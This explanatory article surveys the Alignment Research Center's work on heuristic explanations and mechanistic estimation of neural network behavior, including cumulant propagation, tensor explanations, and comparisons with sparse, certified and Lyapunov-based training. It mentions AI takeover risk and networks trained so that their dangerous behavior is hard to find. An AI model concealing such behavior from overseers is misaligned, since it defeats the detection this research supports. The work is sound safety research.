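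His answer to the danger of assuming good behavior is more convincing. ARC would prefer simpler facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and the model represents it with a tiny set of weights. The fact that a particular model $M$ is nice on every input in the data is about as complicated as $M$. To state it as a fact about the data, we would have to describe the data as inputs drawn at random, minus those on which $M$ would misbehave.

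A preference for simplicity counts heavily against that hypothesis. Suppose it takes a trillion bits to describe $M$, and each extra bit in a hypothesis halves the probability we give it before seeing any data. If $M$ would otherwise misbehave on half of all ordinary inputs, each input on which it is nice counts one bit in favor of the strange hypothesis, so we would need about a trillion such inputs to make up for the hypothesis's complexity. And if $M$ contains machinery that makes it nice, a mechanistic analysis will already predict the good behavior, so the strange hypothesis gains no support from it.

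Some data have no explanation shorter than the data themselves, such as a list of pairs $(x, f(x))$ for a function $f$ picked completely at random. But Christiano thinks a model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning and inference, before it can be misaligned. When a model does such work, he expects ARC to be able to separate a smaller set of facts about the data from the computation that uses them.

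A preference for simple facts could bring back the problem with gravity, because one law is simpler than a long list of things that fall. But this time, ARC could still explain the model's behavior even if the search missed the connection, as long as the search learned the same separate facts as the model.

### Why trust samples of data?

ARC would learn about the data from samples, even though it doesn't generalize from samples of a model's behavior. The overview by a researcher at ARC justifies this difference with the earlier point that training has optimized the weights to look good to us, while nothing has optimized the data that way. That point fails for poisoned data and for data that include the output of other AI systems trained to please people.

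The overview's simplest example is a one-dimensional normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. We have $T$ samples of $x$ and want the average of a function $f(x)$. We could run $f$ on every sample and average the results. ARC would instead use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of $f$ under the resulting distribution. Both methods have a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but ARC's error is smaller unless $f$ is a straight line, in which case the two are equal.

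To see how much smaller, let the true mean be 0 and the standard deviation 1, and let $f(x)$ be 1 when $x$ is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 samples, the typical errors are:

| Threshold | True average of $f$ | Error from running $f$ on every sample | Error from estimating the mean first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.000056 | 0.0000013 |

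In the last row, the 10,000 samples will most likely include no value above 4, so averaging them gives 0. Estimating the mean first typically gives an answer within about 4% of the truth.

The advantage depends on $x$ following a normal distribution. Suppose that one value in 1,000 comes from a different source and is always above 4. The true average in the last row is then about 0.001, but the calculation still gives about 0.00003 however many samples we take. Running $f$ on the samples would show the error, since about ten of the 10,000 values would exceed the threshold. ARC would use richer families of distributions for real data, such as those an image generator can produce, but for rare events it would still rely on the chosen family being right about cases that hardly ever appear in the data.

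ARC has spent very little time on these problems. According to the overview, the problems went within a few months from something ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions that nobody had got around to working on.

A commenter on Matolcsi's critique suggested that ARC could avoid real data altogether by having a generative model produce the inputs and a neural network detect the catastrophes, which would make the whole question a formal one about a computation. Matolcsi replied that the generative model would have learned from real data, so ARC would only have moved the empirical regularities into that model. Also, no formal description covers a system that searches the web or talks to people.

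Jacob Hilton at first hoped that ARC could make a lot of progress without settling the matter. He thought the best case for its research was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks, regardless of how the detailed plans for using it turned out. Matolcsi asked for a valuable application that didn't involve empirical regularities. After thinking about it and talking to others, Hilton decided that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model that poses an alignment problem will have learned from real data.

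The one exception Hilton could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and he didn't find it especially compelling. ARC would only need to explain what was relevant to the catastrophe, in a model that had learned from real data. Even that explanation might depend on empirical regularities, and the restriction to formal inputs would make the result less useful. He still thought it would be easier to work out formal explanations first, because that would make the questions about data more concrete.

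Research on small networks could resolve one remaining disagreement. Matolcsi strongly suspects that ARC will need something like a theory of empirical regularities even to explain a varied collection of networks that solve simple algorithmic tasks. According to Christiano, these networks are purely computational, so ARC should be able to explain them completely without such a theory.

### What are the chances?

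In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To succeed, ARC must find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

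Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano's figure was similar, although he and the colleagues may have had different goals or deadlines in mind. Matolcsi agreed that the project would clearly be worth working on even at those odds.

His own estimate was about 0%. He compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some people laying bricks in Liverpool and others planning the road in New York. But he saw a decent chance that the work would produce a useful technique along the way. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks.

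Matolcsi admitted that his 0% estimate might sound overconfident. But he felt that if he raised it only to avoid sounding that way, the stakes were so high that he would have to go back to work at ARC. His estimate applies to the plan as he knew it in January 2025. When Christiano set out the new plan, Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

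## What has been shown in small networks so far?

ARC's strongest results are about networks with random weights, which need no explanation string. ARC has also worked on a network with one trained layer, but an essential step was still missing when it described that work in 2025.

### Cutting up a sphere

A flat cut through the center of a ball divides its surface in half. Suppose we make $k$ such cuts in random directions and keep one side of each. What fraction of the surface is left? In $n$ dimensions, a vector $v_i$ describes each cut, and a point $x$ is on the side we keep if $v_i \cdot x \ge 0$. In a neural network, this fraction is how often all $k$ neurons in a layer are active at once.

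Assuming the cuts are independent gives an estimated fraction of $2^{-k}$ for $k$ cuts, or 25% for two. The true fraction for two cuts is $\tfrac12 - \alpha/360°$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the vectors. In 100 dimensions, two random vectors are typically about six degrees away from a right angle, which makes the true fraction about 26.6% or 23.4%. An estimator with access to the vectors can correct for this angle, but no simple formula exists for large numbers of cuts.

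The method the Alignment Research Center described in 2025 handles one cut at a time. It represents the remaining region by a polynomial in the coordinates of $x$, which should be close to 1 inside the region and close to 0 outside it. After each cut, it replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial to keep the calculation manageable. At the end, it computes the average of the final polynomial exactly. The degree is the largest $d$ for which $n^d$ is at most the number of runs allowed for sampling. With 100 dimensions and a million runs, $d$ is 3, and a cubic polynomial in 100 variables has about 177,000 coefficients.

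Each simplification loses information, so the estimator must select what to keep. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that the estimator has access to the distribution the remaining cuts will be drawn from, so it can determine which features of the current region are most likely to affect the final average and drop the others.

ARC published notes on this method in 2026, along with versions for other random problems. One version counts the solutions of random logic formulas, and another estimates the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers. The methods roughly match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, except on the permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s, where they are further behind sampling. Strictly speaking, the matching sampling principle doesn't allow even a logarithmic factor.

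### Relations among many neurons

For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulants, which are statistics that describe how random quantities vary together. The first-order cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean of $X$. The second-order cumulants are the variance, $\kappa(X, X)$, and the covariance, $\kappa(X, Y)$, which is positive if $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high together. For three quantities, the following equation defines the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$:

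$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y,Z) + \kappa(Y)\kappa(X,Z) + \kappa(Z)\kappa(X,Y) + \kappa(X,Y,Z)$$

There is one term for every way of dividing the three quantities into groups, and the same rule defines cumulants of higher order.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips, scored as 1 or −1, and let $Z = XY$. Each variable has mean 0, and each pair has covariance 0 because knowing one doesn't help predict the other. But $XYZ$ is always 1, so $\kappa(X,Y,Z) = 1$. Leaving third-order cumulants out of an estimator means assuming that no such three-way relation exists, much as estimating the average of a product by multiplying the two averages means assuming that no two-way relation exists.

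All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution. We can therefore describe a nearly normal distribution quite well with a few low-order cumulants.

### One layer by hand

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses each layer's cumulants to estimate the next layer's, without running the network on any input.

Take two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. The first layer computes $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The calculation is exact so far, because multiplying by weights changes cumulants in a simple way.

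Next, the network replaces negative values with zero, giving $a_1 = \max(0, z_1)$ and $a_2 = \max(0, z_2)$. Each of these has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. To find the covariance, the estimator writes the function $\max(0, z)$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family that is convenient for normal distributions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$, this leads to

$$\kappa(a_1, a_2) \approx 0.25\rho + 0.080\rho^2 + 0.007\rho^4 + \cdots$$

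With $\rho = 0.6$, the covariance is about 0.180.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$ and we want its average. The estimate depends on which cumulants we track:

| What we track | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The mean and variance of $a_1$ and of $a_2$ | 0.329 |
| Also their covariance | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth-order cumulant of $a_1 - a_2$ | 0.206 |
| True average | 0.178 |

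The third-order cumulant of $a_1 - a_2$ is zero by symmetry. The estimates improve slowly because $a_1 - a_2$ is far from normal. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its input is much closer to normal and the low-order cumulants give a better estimate.

Cutting the series for the covariance short also causes less error in wider networks. At width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/16, so the $\rho^4$ term is about one ten-millionth. But the variance of a single neuron corresponds to $\rho = 1$, where stopping after two terms gives 0.330 instead of 0.341, and this error doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, and track one extra number when the highest order is odd. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

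### What ARC has proved about random networks

In 2025 ARC had experiments and a sketch of a proof. The paper by Wu and colleagues gave the full proof in May 2026. It covers a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layered network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The estimator uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs. Most theory about random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, which doesn't show how any particular network behaves.

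The proof requires the following conditions, where $n$ is the width of every layer:

- The weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and the inputs have a standard normal distribution.
- The number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. (The function $\max(0, z)$ isn't one, although Wu and colleagues believe that they could extend the proof.)
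- The tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

Under these conditions, the estimator has a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ and takes time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as sampling. If $\varepsilon^2$ is also at most of order $1/n^2$, a faster version takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ faster than sampling. These errors are averages over the random weights, so the estimate could still be poor for some networks.

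The theorem doesn't specify how wide a network has to be before the method works. Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ gives a squared error at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$. A network with twice as many layers would then need to be twice as wide to keep the same error bound.

### What happened in the experiments

Wu and colleagues tested networks up to 256 neurons wide that use $\max(0, z)$. They ran each network about 17 billion times to find the right answer, then compared their method with sampling at an equal number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, they found:

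| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once the highest order reaches 4 |

A factor of 100 means sampling would need 100 times as many operations to reach the same squared error. The comparison somewhat favors ARC's method, because the count leaves out operations that better code could avoid. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, since ARC hasn't seriously tried to make it fast. ARC has released the code.

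The result on rare events is more relevant to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that each output is the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, their method had a typical relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random samples would probably not include even one such event. The method beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that. So a mechanistic estimator can do much better than the principle requires on rare events, at least when nobody has trained the network to make its dangerous behavior hard to find.

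Depth is a more immediate problem. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that even this first step toward trained networks is incomplete, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the outputs of random MLPs. The first networks had eight hidden layers, and a later round used networks with 32. One team tested ARC's second-order method on 40 of these deeper networks and reported that its squared error was about 39 times that of the team's own sampling-based method. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each more complicated than an MLP layer.

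### Training on the estimate

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use it in place of an ordinary loss. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. Both networks had four hidden layers. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

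They also describe earlier work by Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits by tracking only means and covariances. Low-order cumulants can therefore be enough to train some small networks. Neither experiment used an explanation string, and neither shows that the same estimator would work on a network already trained with ordinary gradient descent.

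### When only the second layer learns

The Alignment Research Center chose a very simple trained network for its first serious attempt. It has $n_0$ inputs and one very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons. Before a final activation function, the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

The first-layer weights $w_i$ are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains the second-layer weights $v_i$ to make the network match a target function. ARC wants an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches sampling for every choice of $v$. It also wants an algorithm that can write this explanation from the complete record of training in about the time training takes.

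ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Training can choose second-layer weights that cancel the simple parts of the hidden neurons' behavior and leave only a complicated relation. For example, two neurons that square their inputs can produce a product:

$$\tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 = x_1 x_2$$

Eight neurons that compute fourth powers can similarly produce $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The first-layer weights in ARC's network are random, but if the layer is wide enough, its neurons vary enough to be combined into the same function.

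Suppose $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and the final activation function replaces negative values with zero. We can try to estimate the average output by treating $f$ as normal and then correcting for higher-order cumulants, as we did for the two-neuron example:

| Highest order included | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 81 |
| True average | 0.20 |

In the random case, adding another cumulant usually improves the estimate. Here each correction makes it much worse, even though every cumulant in the table is exact.

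### Tensors as the explanation

ARC's proposed explanation describes $f$ itself. A polynomial in the inputs can approximate $f$ closely, and its coefficients of degree $d$ fit into a tensor, which is a table with $d$ dimensions, each of length $n_0$. We write these tensors as $S_d$, though ARC uses the Hebrew letter shin. For $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3x_4$, only $S_4$ is nonzero. It has 24 entries equal to $\tfrac1{24}$, one for each ordering of the four inputs.

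The explanation is allowed to be about as long as $v$, which has $n_1$ numbers. According to the Alignment Research Center, the tensors that the estimator needs will fit if sampling would get fewer than $n_1$ runs. Suppose there are ten inputs and a million hidden neurons, and sampling would get 10,000 runs. If the rule from the half-space problem applies here, the estimator needs tensors up to degree four, since $10^4 = 10{,}000$. Together they have 11,111 entries, about 1% of the space available. The tensors might no longer fit if the estimates had to be much more accurate.

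ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn the tensors while gradient descent trains $v$. The formula for $f$ suggests why. Each hidden neuron has its own tensor $A_{d,i}$, which depends only on its fixed first-layer weights, and

$$S_d = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i A_{d,i}$$

If a training step changes each $v_i$ by a small amount $\Delta_i$, then $S_d$ changes by $\sum_i \Delta_i A_{d,i}$. A small change to the network therefore needs only a small change to the explanation, as ARC's argument about search requires. Calculating this sum neuron by neuron would often take longer than the training step. In a very wide layer, however, the sum is close to an average over random neurons, which the explaining algorithm might be able to calculate with less computation.

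Anyone who has the finished weights can also use the same formula to calculate $S_d$, without any record of training. So a complete solution would show that an algorithm can learn a machine-readable explanation and that an estimator can use it, but not that watching the network train was necessary.

The example also doesn't fully fit the formal principle. ARC treats the first-layer weights as the random context, which has to remain unknown until the explanation is fixed. But both the tensors and the trained $v$ depend on those weights. ARC could count both layers as part of the network, but would then need another source of varied questions to prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer.

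### The sum that ARC couldn't finish

Even with the right tensors, the estimator has to calculate the cumulants of $f$, which it does by joining copies of the tensors. To join two tensors along a shared index, we multiply the entries that match on that index and add up the products, as in matrix multiplication. Once we have joined every index to another, a single number is left.

In our example, we can compute the variance from two copies of $S_4$. Joining all four indices of one copy to those of the other gives the sum of squared entries, which is $24 \times (\tfrac1{24})^2 = \tfrac1{24}$. There are 24 ways to pair up the indices, so the variance is $24 \times \tfrac1{24} = 1$.

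The fourth-order cumulant requires four copies, which have 16 indices in all. There are 366,336 ways to pair the indices so that the copies form one connected network. By symmetry, we only need to calculate three patterns. But a realistic $f$ has tensors of many degrees, the number of patterns grows quickly with the order of the cumulant, and ARC's full expression is an infinite sum.

If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. If the layer is only large, the estimator needs a faster way to calculate each tensor network and a way to tell which ones are too small to matter. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center had made partial progress on both problems but solved neither. It had no complete algorithm to test, and it wasn't sure whether a finished one would be faster than sampling in practice.

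The evidence for the trained case is much weaker than for random MLPs. For random MLPs, ARC has a proof for one class of activation functions and experiments with others. For the trained second layer, it has published neither a proof of the full method nor an experiment. ARC believes that the tensors contain enough information and that an algorithm could learn them in time, but no estimator has yet used such tensors to give the right answer.

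### From one trained layer to all of them

Some problems that look only slightly harder than the solved ones are also open. In the half-space problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can handle cuts in uniformly random directions and a few other special cases. If a learning algorithm chooses the cuts, ARC doesn't know whether an explanation could help, or whether the problem is still simple enough to solve without one.

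Recurrent networks are difficult even before training. Like the networks in *AlgZoo*, which ARC tried to explain by hand, they apply the same weights at every step, so interesting structure can build up even if the weights are random. Because a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, ARC thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks might be major progress toward the general principle.

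Training the first layer as well would remove much of what makes the two-layer problem manageable. The tensors $A_{d,i}$ would change at every step, so the explaining algorithm could no longer just add up changes in $v$. The hidden neurons would also stop being independent random samples, so the main shortcut for calculating the sum would no longer work. In a deep network, the later layers would also transform whatever structure the earlier ones had learned.

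The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the whole plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a single step of training as the inductive step. After each training step, the explanation string would have to specify which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. ARC's compression plan is one possible approach, but ARC doesn't think it works quite as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The structure that matters might then appear only in the scrambled result.

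A commenter on ARC's work thought that ARC already knew how to extend a version of its result to networks with limited learned structure, specifically those produced by Bayesian learning on a few data points. That would be an important step if true, but Wu and colleagues list learned MLPs as an open challenge, and ARC doesn't appear to have published the extension.

ARC also does not appear to have published a new result on trained networks between August and early October 2026. A few weeks without one is weak evidence either way, since Christiano allowed six to twelve months for a failure to become apparent. ARC's contest is still about random networks, and AIcrowd, which hosts it, describes the goal of doing the same for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

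## What do other methods that learn an account during training show?

ARC has no finished method for explaining a trained network, so the closest experiments come from researchers with other goals. None of their methods produces a heuristic explanation in ARC's sense, because none would let an estimator answer a wide range of questions about a network as accurately as sampling does. The experiments still give indirect evidence about whether anyone can build an account of a network during training, and what that requires.

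Most of these methods change the network to make the account possible. ARC wants to explain whatever network ordinary training produces, even if it is hard to explain.

### Removing most of the connections

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small networks at OpenAI with almost all of the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They usually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest networks. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

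The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other activation was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in an ordinary network with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

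Gao and colleagues checked the circuits against the network's computation as well as its behavior. The network could still do a task when they disabled everything outside the circuit, and did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. The network computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. The network should therefore close too few brackets at the end of a long list, and tests confirmed that it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

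This is good evidence that the circuits are real, though not that they are complete. They don't fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes in normal use.

A sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary network of comparable ability. Better engineering could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to become as efficient, because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. If computation grows fourfold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer using sparse networks would be about three to five years behind its rivals.

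Even then, training doesn't produce the explanation. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to automate this work one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, noted which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to predict when the weight matters. The program counted as a good description if restoring the weight only where the program predicted it mattered recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

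On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse network reliably passed. In a second sparse network, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary network with the same architecture. Sparse training helps a lot, but most of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it contributes.

In a second approach, OpenAI's researchers train a sparse network beside an existing ordinary one, along with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse network's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. This approach is closer to ARC's plan because the sparse network serves as a separate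 account of an unaltered network. But the evidence so far comes from two tasks in one four-layer network.

### Computing bounds at every step

Changes too small for a person to notice can often fool an image classifier. Certified training aims to produce classifiers for which a program can prove that no small change to a given image alters the answer. At every step, the training program calculates an upper bound on the loss over all the allowed changes, and gradient descent lowers that bound.

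The usual method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If a neuron in the next layer adds them, the method gives it a range from −4 to 4, but the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. The range is too wide because the first result reaches its maximum only when $x_2$ is 1, and the second only when $x_2$ is −1.

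Unlike ARC's estimator, a method that guarantees its bounds has to allow for the worst combination of values. Calculating intervals takes little compute, since each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, but the excess width builds up from layer to layer. Certified training changes the weights so that the intervals stay narrow enough to be useful.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They first trained networks on deliberately altered images, without any bounds. They then used these networks as teachers while training others of the same design with interval bounds. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program proved that the network's answer is right and stays right under every allowed change.

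| Images | Allowed change, as a share of the full pixel range | Accuracy without bounds | Accuracy with bounds | Certified accuracy with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.8% | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| The same photographs | 3.1% | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 0.4% | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

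For the networks trained without bounds, the researchers tried ten images per network and allowed 1,000 seconds per image, but the program could not prove robustness on any of them. Yet on the photographs in the second row, the network trained without bounds withstood a strong set of attacks on 72% of images. It was probably robust in many cases where the program could not prove it.

The method changed the network, which is why an account built in during training succeeded where a later analysis failed. Nobody showed that watching the first network train would have made it any easier to certify, so the result does not support ARC's argument for starting early.

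Larger images remain difficult for certified training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested it on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Accuracy was about 29% on unaltered images, and certified accuracy was about 14%. A network trained without bounds had an accuracy of about 40% on unaltered images.

Progress has also been slower than published results suggest. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully tuned old and new methods on CIFAR-10. They found that, for larger changes to the images, results have improved only marginally since the first interval method. They also showed that choosing settings on the test images, as is common in the field, makes results look better than they are.

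Certification can take a long time even after this kind of training. For one recent method, certifying the selected networks took 1,311 hours in total. A shorter time limit per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing how the networks compared.

According to De Palma, the loosest bounds have worked better for training than tighter ones because they change more smoothly as the weights change. If the same is true of ARC's heuristic estimates, the most accurate estimator may not be the best one to train against.

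Training can't make a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss wrong, because the true loss is always at or below the bound. The best current methods lose this protection during training because they combine intervals with a loss on altered images, but the final proof restores it. ARC's estimates don't have this protection, so training could make them wrong.

A program calculates these certificates from the weights, so they concern the network's computation, but their scope is very narrow. A certificate for a photograph of a dog shows that small changes to the photograph won't alter the network's answer, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes dogs.

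### Training a controller with its certificate

A controller observes the state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Engineers often show that a controller is stable with a Lyapunov function, $V$. It assigns zero to the target state and a positive number to every other state in some region. If $f(x, u(x))$ is the state that follows $x$ when the controller $u$ chooses the action, the main condition is

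$$V(f(x, u(x))) < V(x)$$

for every state in the region except the target. As long as the system also stays inside the region, $V$ keeps falling until the system settles at the target.

Researchers can represent the controller and $V$ as two neural networks and train them together. This resembles ARC's loop more closely than the other methods do, because gradient descent adjusts the network and a separate account of it at the same time. But the training also changes the controller to suit $V$.

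Suppose the controller moves a system from $x$ to $0.5x + x^3$ in one step, and $V(x) = x^2$. From $x = 0.5$ the system moves to 0.375, and $V$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. If training uses only states between −0.6 and 0.6, the condition holds at all of them. But from $x = 0.8$ the system moves to 0.912, and $V$ rises from 0.64 to about 0.83. The certificate is valid only for states less than about 0.71 from the target. A program that finds the failure at 0.8 can add that state to the training data so the next version of the controller handles it better.

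*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which training enforces the condition at sampled states and a formal check then covers the whole region. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) lists several ways to do the check. Some researchers use logic solvers or integer programming to find a violation or prove that none exists, and others use programs that calculate bounds on neural networks. All these methods analyze the computation of both networks together with the system's equations. The proof doesn't depend on how $V$ was found, whereas ARC's explanation string may contain facts that nobody can verify from the weights.

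The most relevant experiment for ARC is in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). Networks trained only on individual failures often take a long time to verify, so this method calculates bounds over whole areas of the state space during training and divides an area into smaller ones where necessary. It saves these divisions, and the final check runs much faster by reusing them. A record made during training can therefore speed up a later analysis. But this training also makes the networks themselves easier to verify, so we can't tell from the speedup how useful such a record would be for an unaltered network.

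Large systems are hard because the number of areas can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a program divided the range of each variable into ten parts, two variables would give 100 areas and twelve would give a trillion. Practical methods divide areas only where they need to, but joint training and formal certification are still challenging, according to the 2026 work on structured certificates.

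A valid proof may also fail to hold for the real machine if the equations it relies on are inaccurate. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns these equations from recorded data, then trains and verifies the two networks. ARC will face a similar problem when it has to learn facts about a model's environment from data.

Here too, people decide in advance what to certify. A Lyapunov function shows that a system will settle, but not why the controller chose a particular action. Engineers would need a different certificate for a different question.

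### Following features through training

Researchers can also study a network without changing it by using checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A common tool is a feature dictionary, which describes a network's activations as sums of a few features from a long list. If researchers learn a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they can't easily match features across checkpoints.

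*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids this with a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own weights for translating between activations and features, but a single training process adjusts all of them, rewarding accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalizing the use of many features. Each feature has a vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the network represents the feature there. If the length is close to zero after 1,000 training steps and large after 10,000, the feature probably formed in between.

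*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses shared dictionaries to study how the last step of language models, which turns internal activations into scores for the next word, changes during pre-training. The models include OLMo-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variation while using about 1–2% of their features at a time. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, a shared dictionary came within ten percentage points of the variation explained by separate dictionaries at every checkpoint. It used 1.9–3.5% of its features at a time, compared with 11–14% for the separate ones.

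These results suggest that much of the structure in this part of a model lasts long enough for one list to describe many stages of training. That is mildly encouraging for ARC, which needs the explanation to change only slightly when the network changes slightly. But the network can change how it uses a feature even when the feature itself lasts.

A dictionary's reconstruction score measures how closely it reproduces values inside the network, which is a stronger check than looking only at outputs. But the score doesn't show that the dictionary captures how the network computes with those values. The missing 8–19% of the variation could also matter a great deal for rare behavior.

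This kind of analysis shows only in hindsight that structure was forming. The program that learns the shared list has access to early and late checkpoints at the same time, so it can use the finished feature to identify its first traces. ARC's explaining algorithm would have to update its string before the finished feature existed.

Checkpoints also leave out most of training. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a network the size of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would take 35 petabytes. Developers save far fewer copies. Structure that forms and gets scrambled between two checkpoints could be missing from both. An algorithm that ran during training would avoid this problem.

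### Where the costs appear

Calculating something about a network at every training step can take little extra computation. Interval bounds require roughly twice as many multiplications as an ordinary pass through the network, and learning a Lyapunov function only requires training a second network. If updating ARC's explanations took similarly little computation, it could fit within the alignment tax ARC hopes for.

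But existing methods lower accuracy or need more computation largely because they change the network, and ARC's calculation of the tax doesn't include those effects. Certified training lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the easier CIFAR-10 case and by almost 20 in the harder one. Sparse training keeps the network's ability but needs at least 100 times the computation. ARC would avoid both problems by leaving the network alone, but it would also lose the changes that make these methods work. It would have to explain networks like the ones the certification program could prove nothing about.

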